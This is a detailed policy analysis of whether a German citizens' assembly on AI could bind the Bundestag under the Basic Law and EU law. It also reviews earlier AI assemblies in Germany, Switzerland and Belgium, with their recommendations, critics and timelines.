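Unions can negotiate rules for a whole company or industry and, within limits, strike for them. Unions matter more to people such as voice actors, who often move from job to job and rarely have a works council to represent them. The BFFS deal shows that a union can win rights that the law does not provide, but also that it may accept terms that some of those affected reject.

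Only about half of the establishments that use generative AI have introduced or plan to introduce rules on its use at work, according to Friedrich and Kagerl. Many small companies also have no works council. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, the people who lose most have no vote in the company that didn't hire them. A works council may even prefer a hiring freeze to dismissals, since it answers to the people who already work there. A national assembly could include young people looking for their first job and propose rules for every workplace, as far as EU law allows, but a works council with the right to block a system can act much sooner.

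## Could an assembly's decisions on AI bind the German state?

Under the Basic Law, the German constitution, a citizens' assembly almost certainly cannot bind the Bundestag or the federal government. The Bundestag and Bundesrat could amend the Basic Law, but lawyers have not settled whether even that would be enough. Even a binding assembly could decide only what Germany itself is free to decide, and the EU has already set much of the law on AI.

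### What the Basic Law allows

Under Article 20 of the Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections and votes and through specific legislative, executive and judicial bodies. Article 77 gives the Bundestag the power to pass federal laws. Under Article 38, members of the Bundestag represent the whole people and are bound only by their conscience, not by instructions, so they could not be required to vote for an assembly's recommendations.

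The Federal Constitutional Court interprets Article 20 as requiring an unbroken "chain of legitimacy" between the people and everyone who exercises state authority. Voters elect the Bundestag, the Bundestag elects the chancellor, the chancellor chooses the ministers, and they or their subordinates appoint officials. An official who fines a company for breaking the AI Act is at the far end of this chain. Assembly members are not part of it, because neither the voters nor anyone the voters elected chose them. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) reached this conclusion in *Neue Formen demokratischer Beteiligung von Bürgern* (2018) and added that participation in binding decisions must be equally open to all citizens.

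Pull the Plug's comparison with a jury doesn't get around this in Germany. Lay judges there do exercise state authority, but a committee picks them from lists approved by local councils, so elected people help choose them.

The most detailed legal opinion on assemblies is the law professor Jan Ziekow's *Rechtsgutachten zu den rechtlichen Rahmenbedingungen des Tätigwerdens von losbasierten Bürgerräten* (2021). Ziekow considers the argument that every voter could in theory be drawn, but finds it insufficient because citizens can decide for themselves whether to vote in an election or referendum but not whether to sit in an assembly. Nor does it help that the assembly mirrors the population, since a retired bus driver who was not drawn does not gain a vote when another retired bus driver is. Mehr Demokratie commissioned the opinion, so Ziekow had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

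Ziekow concludes that the Bundestag may not promise in advance to adopt an assembly's recommendations. This conclusion relies on a 2016 ruling of the Bavarian Constitutional Court about non-binding polls of all voters, which the state's parliament and government could jointly call. The court found the polls inadmissible because the state constitution did not provide for them. It made no difference that both institutions had agreed, since they may not waive the constitution's division of power.

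Ziekow does not object to an advisory assembly, which puts less pressure on politicians than a poll of the whole electorate. But he warns against advertising assemblies as the "mouthpiece" of the population, because under the Basic Law that is the function of elections.

### How far lawyers disagree

Klara Westerlage, a public-law researcher at Leuphana University, starts from the view that representative democracy is in crisis. In *Mitwirkung durch Los?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Westerlage argues that assemblies must have some effect to help, but that giving them power similar to a legislature's would be unconstitutional. Westerlage therefore sees a duty to consider their recommendations as a more suitable way to involve them.

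The legal scholar Matthias Friehe is stricter, objecting that even an advisory assembly can impair the free mandate. Experts at a committee hearing usually contradict each other, which leaves members of parliament free to choose between them, whereas an assembly presents them with a consensus that looks like the will of the citizens. He therefore wants the Bundestag to regulate assemblies in its rules of procedure. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2023) pointed out in reply that those rules don't mention every parliamentary body. The advisory council on sustainable development, for example, works on the basis of a simple resolution. Friehe's worry about pressure resembles Klöckner's, but as a legal argument it would also apply to large demonstrations and clear opinion polls, which put pressure on members too.

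A 2002 Constitutional Court decision leaves some room for bodies in which only some members have full democratic legitimacy. When such a body appoints an official, most of the people who vote for the decision must be fully legitimised members. If a body of elected politicians and people drawn by lot passed a proposal by 55 votes to 45, at least 28 of the 55 would have to be politicians for the decision to have full legitimacy.

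The research service thought that this might allow a legislature with a minority of members chosen by lot, especially if it decided only on a few subjects, such as electoral law or members' pay. Mehr Demokratie has proposed commissions in which politicians work with people drawn by lot. But if elected members can always block the others, such a body gives Fairness Jetzt little of what it wants.

According to Verfassungsblog's *Wer ist dabei?* (2025), 14.1 million people in Germany cannot vote in federal elections because they are not German citizens, but they can take part in assemblies. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1990 that "the people" in Article 20 means German citizens, so a binding assembly might have to exclude these residents, even though they are as likely as anyone else to have software sort their job applications.

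### Could an amendment make it possible?

An amendment needs two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, or 420 of 630, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat. None of the SPD, the Greens or the Left has called for a binding assembly, and even if all three did, they would be 151 seats short in the Bundestag.

Even an amendment passed by a large enough majority might fail in court, because Article 79 allows parliament to adjust the basic principles of Article 20 but not to abandon them. Democracy is one of these principles, and the research service considered whether elections are an indispensable part of it. In favour of that view, elections involve all voters and let them replace a representative they are unhappy with. Widespread use of lotteries could also make political parties dispensable, although the Basic Law gives parties a role in forming the people's will. On the other hand,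 elected members are not legally bound to do what their voters expect, and a lottery can reproduce the make-up of the population more accurately than an election. The service found no court rulings or legal literature on the question and called it new territory.

An amendment for a single assembly on AI would probably have a better chance than one that replaced the Bundestag with a lottery, because voters would keep control of everything else. But people would still have an unequal chance to take part. A referendum on the assembly's proposals would avoid that problem, as Article 20 mentions votes of the people.

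### Weaker forms of obligation

There are several options between pure advice and a binding decision, and some need only a Bundestag resolution. For assemblies that the Bundestag sets up, the last two rows of the table draw on the research service's paper and the rest on Ziekow's opinion.

| What happens to the recommendations | What it would take |
|---|---|
| The Bundestag may ignore them | A resolution to set up the assembly |
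| The Bundestag must debate them at least once, in committee or plenary | A resolution or a change to its rules of procedure |
| The Bundestag must report publicly on how far it has carried them out | A law |
| The Bundestag must give reasons for rejecting them, or report by a deadline | A constitutional amendment |
| The Bundestag promises in advance to adopt them | A constitutional amendment |
| Voters decide on them in a federal referendum | A constitutional amendment |
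| They bind the state directly | A constitutional amendment, if Article 79 allows one |

The Bundestag could therefore easily introduce the simplest form of the duty to consider by including it in the resolution that sets up an AI assembly. But this would require less of the Bundestag than it did voluntarily for the food assembly. Former members of that assembly mainly felt that action or an explanation was missing, and Ziekow thinks a general duty to explain would require changing the Basic Law. The Bundestag could still give its reasons voluntarily.

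The position is slightly different if the government commissions the assembly, as Fairness Jetzt's petition seems to intend. A law could then require ministers to state by a fixed date which recommendations they had decided to carry out, which they had rejected and which they were still considering. It could not force them to decide by that date or to disclose how they were reaching a decision, because the Basic Law protects the government's internal deliberations.

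Verfassungsblog's *Grundpfeiler eines Rahmengesetzes für konsultative Bürgerräte* (2025) proposes a federal framework law that would settle who can initiate an assembly, who chooses the topic and who takes part. Belgium's German-speaking Community has had such a law since 2019. It provides for regular assemblies, drawn by lot, that make recommendations to the regional parliament. *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* (Clarenne, 2023) describes this as a special form of consultation in an uncertain constitutional framework. The Belgian model is therefore only advisory, even though it is permanent and has its own legal basis.

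A chancellor could still promise to introduce the citizens' original text as a government bill, and a party leader could promise to campaign for it. Such promises would probably be lawful as long as members of parliament remained free to vote against the bill, but nobody could enforce them. They would at least address the problem seen in France, where ministers rewrote the citizens' text.

### Referendums

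The Basic Law provides for federal referendums only on redrawing the borders of the states. The Bavarian ruling suggests that even a non-binding national vote on the assembly's proposals would need a constitutional basis.

Voters have more power to make binding decisions at the local and state levels than at the federal level. Many towns can hold binding referendums on local matters, and Mehr Demokratie (2025) reports that the town of Osterburg has had good experience combining one with an assembly. All 16 state constitutions also let voters pass laws. A campaign could organise an assembly on AI in Berlin's schools, for example, turn its recommendations into a state bill and collect signatures for a referendum. The hurdles are high, and a state parliament can usually change the law later, but this is the closest thing to a binding assembly that campaigners could pursue without amending the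 Basic Law. It works only for subjects the states legislate on, mainly schools, universities and most of the police.

Ziekow also suggested two procedures that would let citizens demand an assembly. Under the first, 200,000 signatures would oblige the Bundestag to decide whether to hold one. The Bundestag could introduce this through its own rules. Under the second, about 500,000 signatures would oblige it to hold the assembly, but introducing this procedure would require a constitutional amendment. Neither procedure exists, so the number of people who sign Fairness Jetzt's petition has no direct legal effect.

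### What the EU has already decided

An assembly could not change the EU's AI Act, even if it had full power over German law. EU law takes precedence over national law, and the Act is meant to create a single market for AI. Its preamble states that member states may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. Germany therefore could not ban the sale of a hiring system that meets the EU's requirements.

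| Question | Who decides | What Germany could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses of AI are illegal everywhere | EU | Argue for changes in the Council |
| What makers of high-risk systems must do | EU | Argue for changes in the Council |
| Rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | EU, with the European Commission as supervisor | Argue for changes in the Council |
| Supervision and penalties | Germany, within EU limits | Give authorities more staff, fine public bodies |
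| Protection of workers | Both | Pass rules more favourable to workers |
| Facial recognition by the police | Both | Forbid uses that the EU permits |
| AI bought by public bodies | Germany, under EU procurement law | Decide not to use AI for certain tasks |
| Location of data centres | Germany, mainly towns and states | Change planning and energy law |
| Military AI | Germany | Renounce certain weapons |

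The first three rows include the decisions that matter most to people who fear very powerful AI. A German assembly could ask the federal government to seek stricter rules, but Germany has only one of 27 seats in the Council. Article 23 of the Basic Law only requires the government to take the Bundestag's opinions into account when it negotiates there, so it would be odd if an assembly could bind it.

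Germany has the clearest permission to go further than the AI Act on workers' rights. Article 2 of the Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. The Bundestag could probably forbid employers to dismiss people based solely on an AI system's assessment, or give works councils a veto over more kinds of software. It is less clear whether the exception also covers job applicants, since the employer has not yet hired them.

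The Act largely forbids police from using live facial recognition in public places but permits exceptions, such as searching for a kidnapped child or a suspect in a serious crime. These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to use them. An assembly could recommend that Germany pass no such law, or that it restrict searches of recorded footage more than the EU does. The Bundestag would have to act for the federal police and criminal investigations, and the 16 state parliaments for most other police work.

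Public bodies have the simpler option of not buying AI. A job centre doesn't have to buy a chatbot, and a ministry can decide that staff will handle benefit claims. If it does buy AI, it can set requirements for the product, but for larger contracts it must treat bidders from across the EU equally.

The AI Act has no rules on where to build data centres. Towns draw up local development plans, states plan for whole regions, and federal law sets requirements such as the reuse of waste heat. The town and the permit authorities would normally still decide for or against a particular site, whatever a national assembly recommended.

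The Act also exempts military AI, so Germany could carry out, for its own armed forces only, the demand made at the June rally to put automatic weapons off limits.

### Germany's implementing law

Germany's law implementing the AI Act, the KI-MIG, contains the rules on supervision and penalties. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the Bundestag document containing the bill, and Germany was almost a year late. In March 2026 the Bundesrat objected that the bill would create duplicate structures at federal and state level, according to the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). But it cleared the law on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026).

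The law took effect on 29 July, and the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced the same day that it was taking up its new role, which includes checking AI used to manage workers. It also runs a central office for complaints about breaches of the AI Act, including those that another authority must investigate.

The EU sets the upper limits for the largest fines, which can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for banned uses. The German law adds fines of up to 50,000 euros for some other breaches. For example, an employer that uses a high-risk system can be fined for failing to explain the system's role in a decision to the person affected. This could help a job applicant rejected by software, but she must first know about the software, and most of the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. The German law also extends the country's whistleblower protection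 to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Public bodies pay no fines under the law, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt. The AI Act left this choice to the member states. One argument for the exemption is that a fine would only move public money from one budget to another, but the exemption also leaves less pressure on the authorities whose decisions people can't avoid. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a federal revenue authority of breaking the rules on AI, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers. If the two can't agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

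An assembly could recommend changing either rule, and the Bundestag could make the change by ordinary majority without EU approval. These questions are small compared with "the use of AI", but they are among the few on which German politicians could carry out a recommendation in full.

The government must evaluate the new system of authorities by the end of January 2028 and again by July 2029, and report to the Bundestag each time. The second evaluation must consider how well the system supports innovation and how much bureaucracy it causes, and take into account the views of consumer groups, unions, employers and civil society. The resolution that the Bundestag (2026) passed with the law likewise welcomed the aim of a framework that favours innovation and avoids red tape. An assembly held in 2027 could deliver its recommendations in time for both reports.

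### An example: AI training on employees' voices

Suppose an assembly recommends that companies may train AI on their employees' voices only if the employees freely consent, and adds that consent is not free if people who refuse lose work. The dispute between Netflix and German voice actors could easily lead to such a proposal.

The Bundestag could pass an assembly's proposals on labour law or copyright as federal law, since it is responsible for both areas. The government, the Bundesrat or a group of Bundestag members would have to introduce the bill, because an assembly has no right to do so. The bill would then need an ordinary majority in the Bundestag and would go to the Bundesrat as usual.

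EU law would leave room for the rule, but how much is uncertain. The AI Act's exception for workers covers employers' use of AI, and training a system on recordings may not count as use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the better basis because it lets member states pass more specific rules on employees' data. The GDPR already requires consent to be freely given, but a company can sometimes process data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the employee's. The German law would remove that option for voice recordings.

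In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about video lessons by teachers in Hesse, that national rules on employees' data must add real safeguards and may not merely repeat the GDPR. A law that required a separate consent form, banned penalties for refusal and included a right to have recordings removed from future training would be more likely to pass this test than one that only demanded "free" consent. It would also have to define who counts as an employee, or companies might avoid it by hiring voice actors as freelancers. Extending it to freelancers would be fairer but legally riskier, because the GDPR's special permission for such national rules covers only employment.

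No one could force the Bundestag to pass a law proposed by the assembly. If the assembly were advisory, the Bundestag could ignore the proposal. If the Bundestag had a duty to consider it, a committee would have to debate it once but could then drop it. If the chancellor had promised to introduce the citizens' text as a bill, members could still vote it down. A law making the assembly's decisions binding would not help, because it would probably be unconstitutional and a later majority could repeal it anyway.

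After a constitutional amendment, a court might be able to find that the Bundestag had failed in its duty. It would still be hard to make members vote for a particular text, so the amendment would have to let the assembly's recommendation become law without their vote. The assembly would then have to write a finished law, including the definition of an employee, instead of a recommendation that officials turn into one.

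Companies would have to obey the rule once it was law, however it had come about. Actors could sue, and data protection authorities could impose fines. A company could argue in court that Germany had gone further than the GDPR allows. If the Court of Justice agreed, German courts would have to set the rule aside, even if the assembly had been unanimous and the Basic Law had made its decision binding.

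## What earlier citizens' assemblies on AI concluded and changed

People drawn by lot have already deliberated on AI in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium. Their assemblies were all advisory, but they are the best available test of Fairness Jetzt's assumption that ordinary people can give useful advice on AI.

### Two assemblies run by AI researchers

The closest German precedent is "AI and Freedom", an assembly that the University of Tübingen held between September and December 2024. A university research centre that studies how scientists communicate about AI started the project in January 2024. The money came from the university's excellence funding and the Volkswagen Foundation. Mehr Demokratie and a group of academics advised on the procedure.

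The 40 members came from four municipalities in Baden-Württemberg, according to the University of Tübingen's *Bürgerrat empfiehlt bürgernahe KI-Forschung* (2025). Reutlingen stood for cities, Waiblingen for medium-sized towns, Hemsbach for small towns and Kleines Wiesental for villages. The organisers balanced the group by age, education and migration background, but people living elsewhere, including in Stuttgart, could not be selected.

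The members were asked how science and society could together shape the future of AI research, according to Cyber Valley's *Citizens' Assembly "Artificial intelligence and freedom"* (2024). Cyber Valley, a partner of the assembly, is a network of research institutes, companies and public bodies working on AI in the region. The question did not cover rules for companies. Over four sessions, the members spoke with ethicists, AI experts and people who use AI, and formed groups on medicine, transport and the media.

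The members made nine recommendations. Several would make it easier and safer for patients and road users to donate data to researchers, with elected bodies checking that researchers handled the data ethically. Another would create an office where citizens could propose research projects. Experts would review proposals that had enough supporters, and public money would fund those that passed. The members also wanted researchers to be open about the uncertainties of AI in medicine and traffic, so that people would not overestimate their safety.

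Petra Olschowski, the state's science minister, accepted the recommendations on 10 March 2025 and called the assembly pioneering work. Her ministry, Cyber Valley and a research cluster at the university could then decide for themselves what to do with them. It is unclear which of the nine recommendations, if any, they have carried out.

The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) took up a broader question a year later. Its AI centre and the University of Geneva invited 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland to deliberate over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses and that 734 people answered a questionnaire. Only 177 of them were willing and able to come for four days, about 2.5 percent of everyone who had received a letter.

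The questionnaire gives some idea of what people thought before any deliberation. Seventy percent of respondents wanted the authorities to regulate AI strictly, and 63 percent were very worried that it could become too powerful or uncontrollable. While 57 percent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, only 10 percent trusted technology companies to do so. The respondents were not quite typical, since nine in ten people who received the letter had ignored it, and the organisers suspected that the technical subject had put some of those people off.

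Volunteers were better educated and less often right-wing than the other respondents. The organisers corrected for this with a weighted draw, which lowered the share of people with a university degree from 49 percent among volunteers to 37.5 percent among assembly members. The correction worked less well for politics. People who placed themselves clearly on the right made up 11 percent of respondents and 8 percent of the assembly, a difference of about one person.

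The members heard mainly from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, Olga Baranova of the association CH++, and two members of the national parliament. The assembly members reduced eight groups of issues to five and wrote 20 proposals, half for politicians and half for society at large. They wanted politicians to set up a federal office for AI, fund research over the long term, create an independent body to audit AI, and tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres, so that people would keep meeting each other in an "all-AI" world.

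No public authority had commissioned the assembly, so none had promised to respond to its proposals. When the report appeared in February 2026, the organisers said they would publicise the proposals and explore how politicians and institutions might use them.

### The panel for Belgium's EU presidency

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, and its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, asked a panel of 60 people how AI should develop in Europe. The ministry announced that the panel's vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government.

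The ministry's contractors sent 16,200 letters and got 1,170 positive replies, or 7 percent, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). They sent half the letters to people in poorer circumstances, who volunteer less often, and reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25. Each member received 320 euros, and parents could use free childcare. Only three of the 60 members dropped out. Even so, people with no more than primary education got two places, although their share of the population would have given them four.

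The panel met on three weekends between February and April 2024. Members began by trying out 15 uses of AI, from medicine to defence. Experts then answered members' written questions, and on the last weekend others commented on the draft. The organisers left out how AI works because they saw the citizens' expertise as social and human. They also asked for a vision of the future instead of recommendations, since detailed advice might soon be out of date.

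The members adopted nine "key messages" almost unanimously. They said that AI should help workers without replacing them, and that a person should be involved throughout any important decision that uses it. They objected that the AI Act treats deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) as a low risk, and wanted them in the high-risk category. They called the dominance of a few companies a danger to democracy. They also wanted Europe to invest much more in its own AI and to lead efforts to reach global agreements.

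Timing limited what the panel could achieve. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the most important European law on the subject, on 9 December 2023, a month before the invitations went out. The members presented their work on 25 May 2024. Dubravka Šuica, then a vice-president of the European Commission, agreed at the event that AI should leave no one behind (AGE Platform Europe, 2024). EU leaders adopted their priorities for the next five years a month later, but there is no sign that the panel changed them.

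Some EU rules have since moved closer to the panel's views. The members had named fake nude images as a threat to people's privacy, and the EU now bans AI systems that make them. Many others had also demanded action on such images, so there is little reason to credit the panel with the ban. The EU still does not classify deepfakes in general as high-risk.

### Disinformation and care

Two larger German assemblies dealt with AI as part of another subject. One, the Forum gegen Fakes ("Forum against Fakes"), was about disinformation. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, organised it in 2024 in cooperation with the federal interior ministry and two other foundations. More than 120 people from all 16 states met for nine days between March and May, partly in Berlin and partly online.

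Anyone else could take part online. *Forum gegen Fakes* (Renkamp, Roch and colleagues, 2024) reports 423,992 participants in three online rounds, though some people may have taken part more than once. Participants proposed ideas, commented on early drafts and voted on the assembly's 28 measures. A requirement to label AI-generated content won 73 percent approval. The online rounds are one answer to the complaint that a small group drawn by lot leaves everyone else out, but their participants were self-selected.

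The assembly put education first. It also called for a central office to check suspected disinformation and a rule requiring social media platforms to spend 1 percent of their worldwide turnover on fighting it. The members argued at length about whether such measures would restrict free speech. In September 2024 they handed their report to the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, whose ministry planned to use it for a government strategy. That government was voted out in the early election five months later.

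The most recent assembly, in North Rhine-Westphalia, recommended a chatbot for questions about care. The state parliament commissioned it, giving it official backing that the Tübingen and Lausanne assemblies lacked. Of 5,000 people invited, 376 applied and 78 became members, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026). The members met between April and June 2026, for eight days according to Mehr Demokratie or seven according to the nexus Institut, which organised the meetings.

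The chatbot would also let people send applications directly to care insurers and other agencies. The members wanted nursing homes to use robots widely to relieve their staff, and insurers to agree on minimum standards for care apps. They insisted on human help, such as neighbourhood nurses, alongside the technology. The full state parliament was due to debate the proposals before a committee took them up.

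AI also came up in Brussels in autumn 2026, when about 65 residents were to advise the regional government on sustainable and fair digital technology, with help from an AI institute (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). Internationally, Connected by Data campaigns in *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* to make citizens' deliberation part of the talks between governments.

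### Bans, oversight, education or a pause?

The members of these assemblies mostly wanted governments to supervise AI and teach people about it. Outright bans were rare.

| Assembly | Limits, levies and penalties | Oversight | Education and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen | None | Elected bodies check the use of donated data | Plain language about research and its uncertainties |
| French-speaking Switzerland | Levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses; authors may refuse the use of their work | Federal AI office; independent audit body | Courses for all ages |
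| Belgium | Penalties for AI of little value to society; removal of misused systems from the market | Deepfakes as high-risk; EU access to training data | AI in school curricula; public campaigns |
| Forum gegen Fakes | Platforms spend 1% of turnover on fighting disinformation | Central office for disinformation | Media literacy for pupils and adults |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | None known | Minimum standards for care apps | Local staff who help with digital services |

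None of the five assemblies is known to have asked for a pause in AI development. The Belgian panel wanted Europe to develop AI faster and worried that global agreements might hold it back. The Swiss members thought AI was perhaps advancing too quickly for politics, but concluded that politicians should hurry. The members summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and wanted to limit how far AI systems may decide things on their own.

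This is only weak evidence that an assembly would not demand a halt, because no organiser asked whether development should continue. People who come to discuss how AI can help in old age are unlikely to propose stopping it. The Belgian members also met in early 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now.

Some of the assemblies' proposals are much closer to law than others. The most precise is the proposed rule that platforms must spend 1 percent of their turnover. Lawmakers would still have to define which spending counts, or a platform could comply by relabeling the moderators it already employs. Germany could hardly impose the rule alone, because the EU regulates the large platforms.

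The Belgian demand on deepfakes also specifies which law to change and how. The change might disappoint its supporters, because the high-risk category mainly puts duties on companies that supply AI systems. It would probably not affect someone who uses a freely available program to humiliate a classmate. The panel also saw this problem and separately called for quick penalties and more police.

The Swiss levy on job losses is much further from a finished law. If a bank installs an AI system from an American company and cuts 100 jobs during a recession, the proposal does not settle whether the bank or the American company is the "provider", what the rate would be, or how the tax office should separate the effect of AI from that of the recession, which economists struggle to do even with good data.

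Vague proposals are normal for an advisory assembly. Citizens can decide that companies that profit from replacing workers should help pay for retraining, and officials can then look for a workable tax. Vagueness becomes a problem if the text is to bind the state, because whoever fills in the details then has much of the power. In the Swiss case, that power would include setting the rate of the levy, which could be 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

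### Is AI too technical?

Some of what the citizens wrote could support critics' doubts. The Belgian panel reported that AI would change the jobs of around 60 percent of workers and that 7 percent of jobs would disappear, citing the International Monetary Fund for both figures. The 60 percent figure is a familiar estimate of the share of jobs in advanced economies that are exposed to AI, and it does not predict job losses. In its chapter on defence, the panel described AI systems as rational and insensitive to emotions. AI systems do not get angry, but they can present wrong answers as certain and pick up biases from their training data.

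The Swiss members proposed a label to certify that a person had made a text or picture, perhaps secured by a digital signature. Such a signature can prove who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer made the work without AI. An author could sign a story written by a chatbot and still receive the label. The label would therefore need other proof, such as drafts or spot checks.

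Errors like these would matter in a law, but specialists could easily find and correct most of them. Other recommendations, such as giving a doctor the final say over a diagnosis or letting artists refuse the use of their work, need little technical knowledge. The voice actors' dispute with Netflix is about much the same question as the Swiss proposal on authors' rights, and even lawyers disagree about it.

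The Belgian panel admitted that it had not fully developed its view on the economy and suggested a separate panel on the subject. One member questioned whether the economy belonged in the report, and another thought politicians should first inform citizens better. In North Rhine-Westphalia, many members had worked in health care or looked after relatives, so they may have known more than a software engineer about daily life in a nursing home.

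The amount of teaching seems to matter. The Swiss assembly opened with a lecture on how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. The Belgian organisers gave no briefing at the start. Petit and Oleart, who observed all three weekends, found in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the early discussions lacked a common understanding of what AI was. They saw the same problem at a 2023 EU panel on virtual worlds, where a participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse on the last weekend.

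None of the published results includes a test of members' knowledge before and after their assembly, so it is hard to say how much they learned. The organisers in Belgium and Switzerland measured opinions instead. A before-and-after quiz would be cheap and would give a German assembly a better answer to its critics than members' satisfaction.

### Who steers the result?

The parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia asked its citizens' assembly how digital progress and AI could support a self-determined life in old age. According to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* (2026), the parliament also chose five subtopics, some of which mentioned limits. The members recommended a chatbot and robots. If the parliament had asked how to improve care, with AI as one option among many, they might have recommended the same things, but they might also have spent their time on wages and staffing.

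The choice of speakers is harder for outsiders to check. Petit and Oleart found that most of the more than 40 experts at the Belgian panel came from universities, consultancies and business. Trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. The reading list included a book by the president of Microsoft. When a participant pointed out that the discussion of AI in war had covered Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, a moderator interrupted and called on someone else.

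Their most serious finding is that the organisers thought members had become too critical of AI and changed the selection of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. Over the three weekends, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The presidency's report presents such shifts as proof that panels transform people, but the figures don't show whether members learned something reassuring or the organisers picked reassuring speakers.

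Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel was "citizenwashing", meaning it lent public approval to policies that governments and industry already favoured. They are openly critical of the format, and in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking small groups. But they observed the panel closely, and the presidency's own report confirms part of their account, including the lack of an initial briefing.

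Their case is weaker about the result, because the panel did not simply endorse existing policy. They write that the economic proposals were mostly about private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business. The panel did want more investment, but it also criticised monopolies, considered a universal basic income, and wanted to penalise AI that harms the environment without benefiting society. Even Press Club (2024), which carried the presidency's announcement, noted that EU policy did not sufficiently cover the members' concerns about deepfakes and the environment.

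The EPFL AI Center organised and partly paid for the Swiss assembly, and its own professor gave much of the expert evidence. The members then asked the government for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL among the examples. They may well have been right, and the public already trusted Switzerland's universities before the assembly. But a ministry that received the proposal would be wise to treat it with some caution because of EPFL's role.

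Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Such ratings are a good way to detect a rude moderator or an obviously one-sided talk, but participants can't easily notice that a speaker they have never heard of is missing.

Supporters have several remedies. The Belgian panel had an oversight committee of outside experts, which met four times and could attend the sessions, though it evidently did not prevent the problems that Petit and Oleart describe. The Bundestag let its parliamentary groups nominate the advisory board for the food assembly. The organiser of an AI assembly could also give unions, companies, digital-rights groups and people worried about catastrophic risks the same number of speakers each, and publish the list before the first meeting. Petit and Oleart, who do not reject deliberation itself, want assemblies to have closer links with unions, civil society and parties,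 which would bring in more conflict from the start.

The question may need the same treatment, and letting members rewrite it on the first weekend would help. The Belgian and Swiss members could at least choose their own themes, which probably explains why a report on AI mentions scouts and theatre groups.

### Months of deliberation

An assembly takes time to set up, and more time passes before anyone in power receives the result:

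| Assembly | Starting point | Result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen | Project starts, January 2024 | Handover, March 2025 | 14 months |
| Forum gegen Fakes | Online consultation opens, January 2024 | Handover, September 2024 | 7½ months |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Parliament approves the topic, December 2025 | Handover, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Belgium | Letters go out, January 2024 | Presentation, May 2024 | 4½ months |
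| French-speaking Switzerland | First meeting, November 2025 | Report, February 2026 | 3 months |

The starting points differ, so the figures are only a rough guide. North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, decided to hold an assembly almost a year before it chose a topic.

AI can change a lot in that time. The Belgian organisers used a version of GPT-4 to summarise some of the discussions and were impressed that it could take in about 15 pages of transcript at once. Newer models could soon take in far more. If an assembly had recommended safety rules based on what GPT-4 could do, it would have had to start again.

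Supporters can reply that lawmaking is even slower. Four years will have passed between the EU's agreement on the AI Act and the start of most of its duties for high-risk systems. Five months of deliberation would be a small delay by comparison, especially if citizens met while officials were drafting the law. The delay matters more when a government has to react to a new danger within days. No assembly could act that fast, and a parliament could do so only if it had already given a regulator emergency powers.

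Members can also choose principles that stay relevant for longer. The Belgian panel's view that a person should stay involved in medical decisions makes as much sense now as it did in 2024. But a principle that fits every future system gives a court little to enforce. If the assembly says that "a human must be involved", a clinic could let a doctor approve 200 AI diagnoses an hour and claim to comply. A rule that a doctor must spend at least five minutes on each diagnosis is enforceable but may be pointless in two years. This conflict would be more serious for a binding assembly than for an advisory one, since nobody could quietly update a binding text.

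A standing assembly could reduce the delay because it would keep its staff, budget and procedures and need only new members and a new question. The people in Tübingen proposed something similar when they called for permanent citizens' councils to advise researchers on AI in transport. Brussels comes closest in practice. Its meeting on digital technology is the fourth round of a recurring climate assembly, so the region already had a procedure.

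A further step would be to keep members on call. In Belgium, more than six weeks passed between the invitations and the assembly's first weekend. If the Bundestag had 300 people who had already taken an introductory course on AI and agreed to serve for a year, it could ask 100 of them to meet within a fortnight when a new question came up. The same people could later check whether their earlier advice still held.

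That speed would somewhat weaken the idea behind the lottery. After a year of briefings, the 300 members would know more about AI than their neighbours and might think differently about it. Lobbyists would also have a year to find out who they were. Short terms and staggered replacement would limit both problems, but every new member would need to be taught.

None of this would be fast enough for the global assembly that Landemore proposes, which would have to judge new systems repeatedly while companies waited or went ahead without it. Most of the questions that Germany can decide for itself are less urgent. An assembly can spend half a year discussing rules on hiring software or police cameras, provided that someone reviews the rules regularly afterwards.
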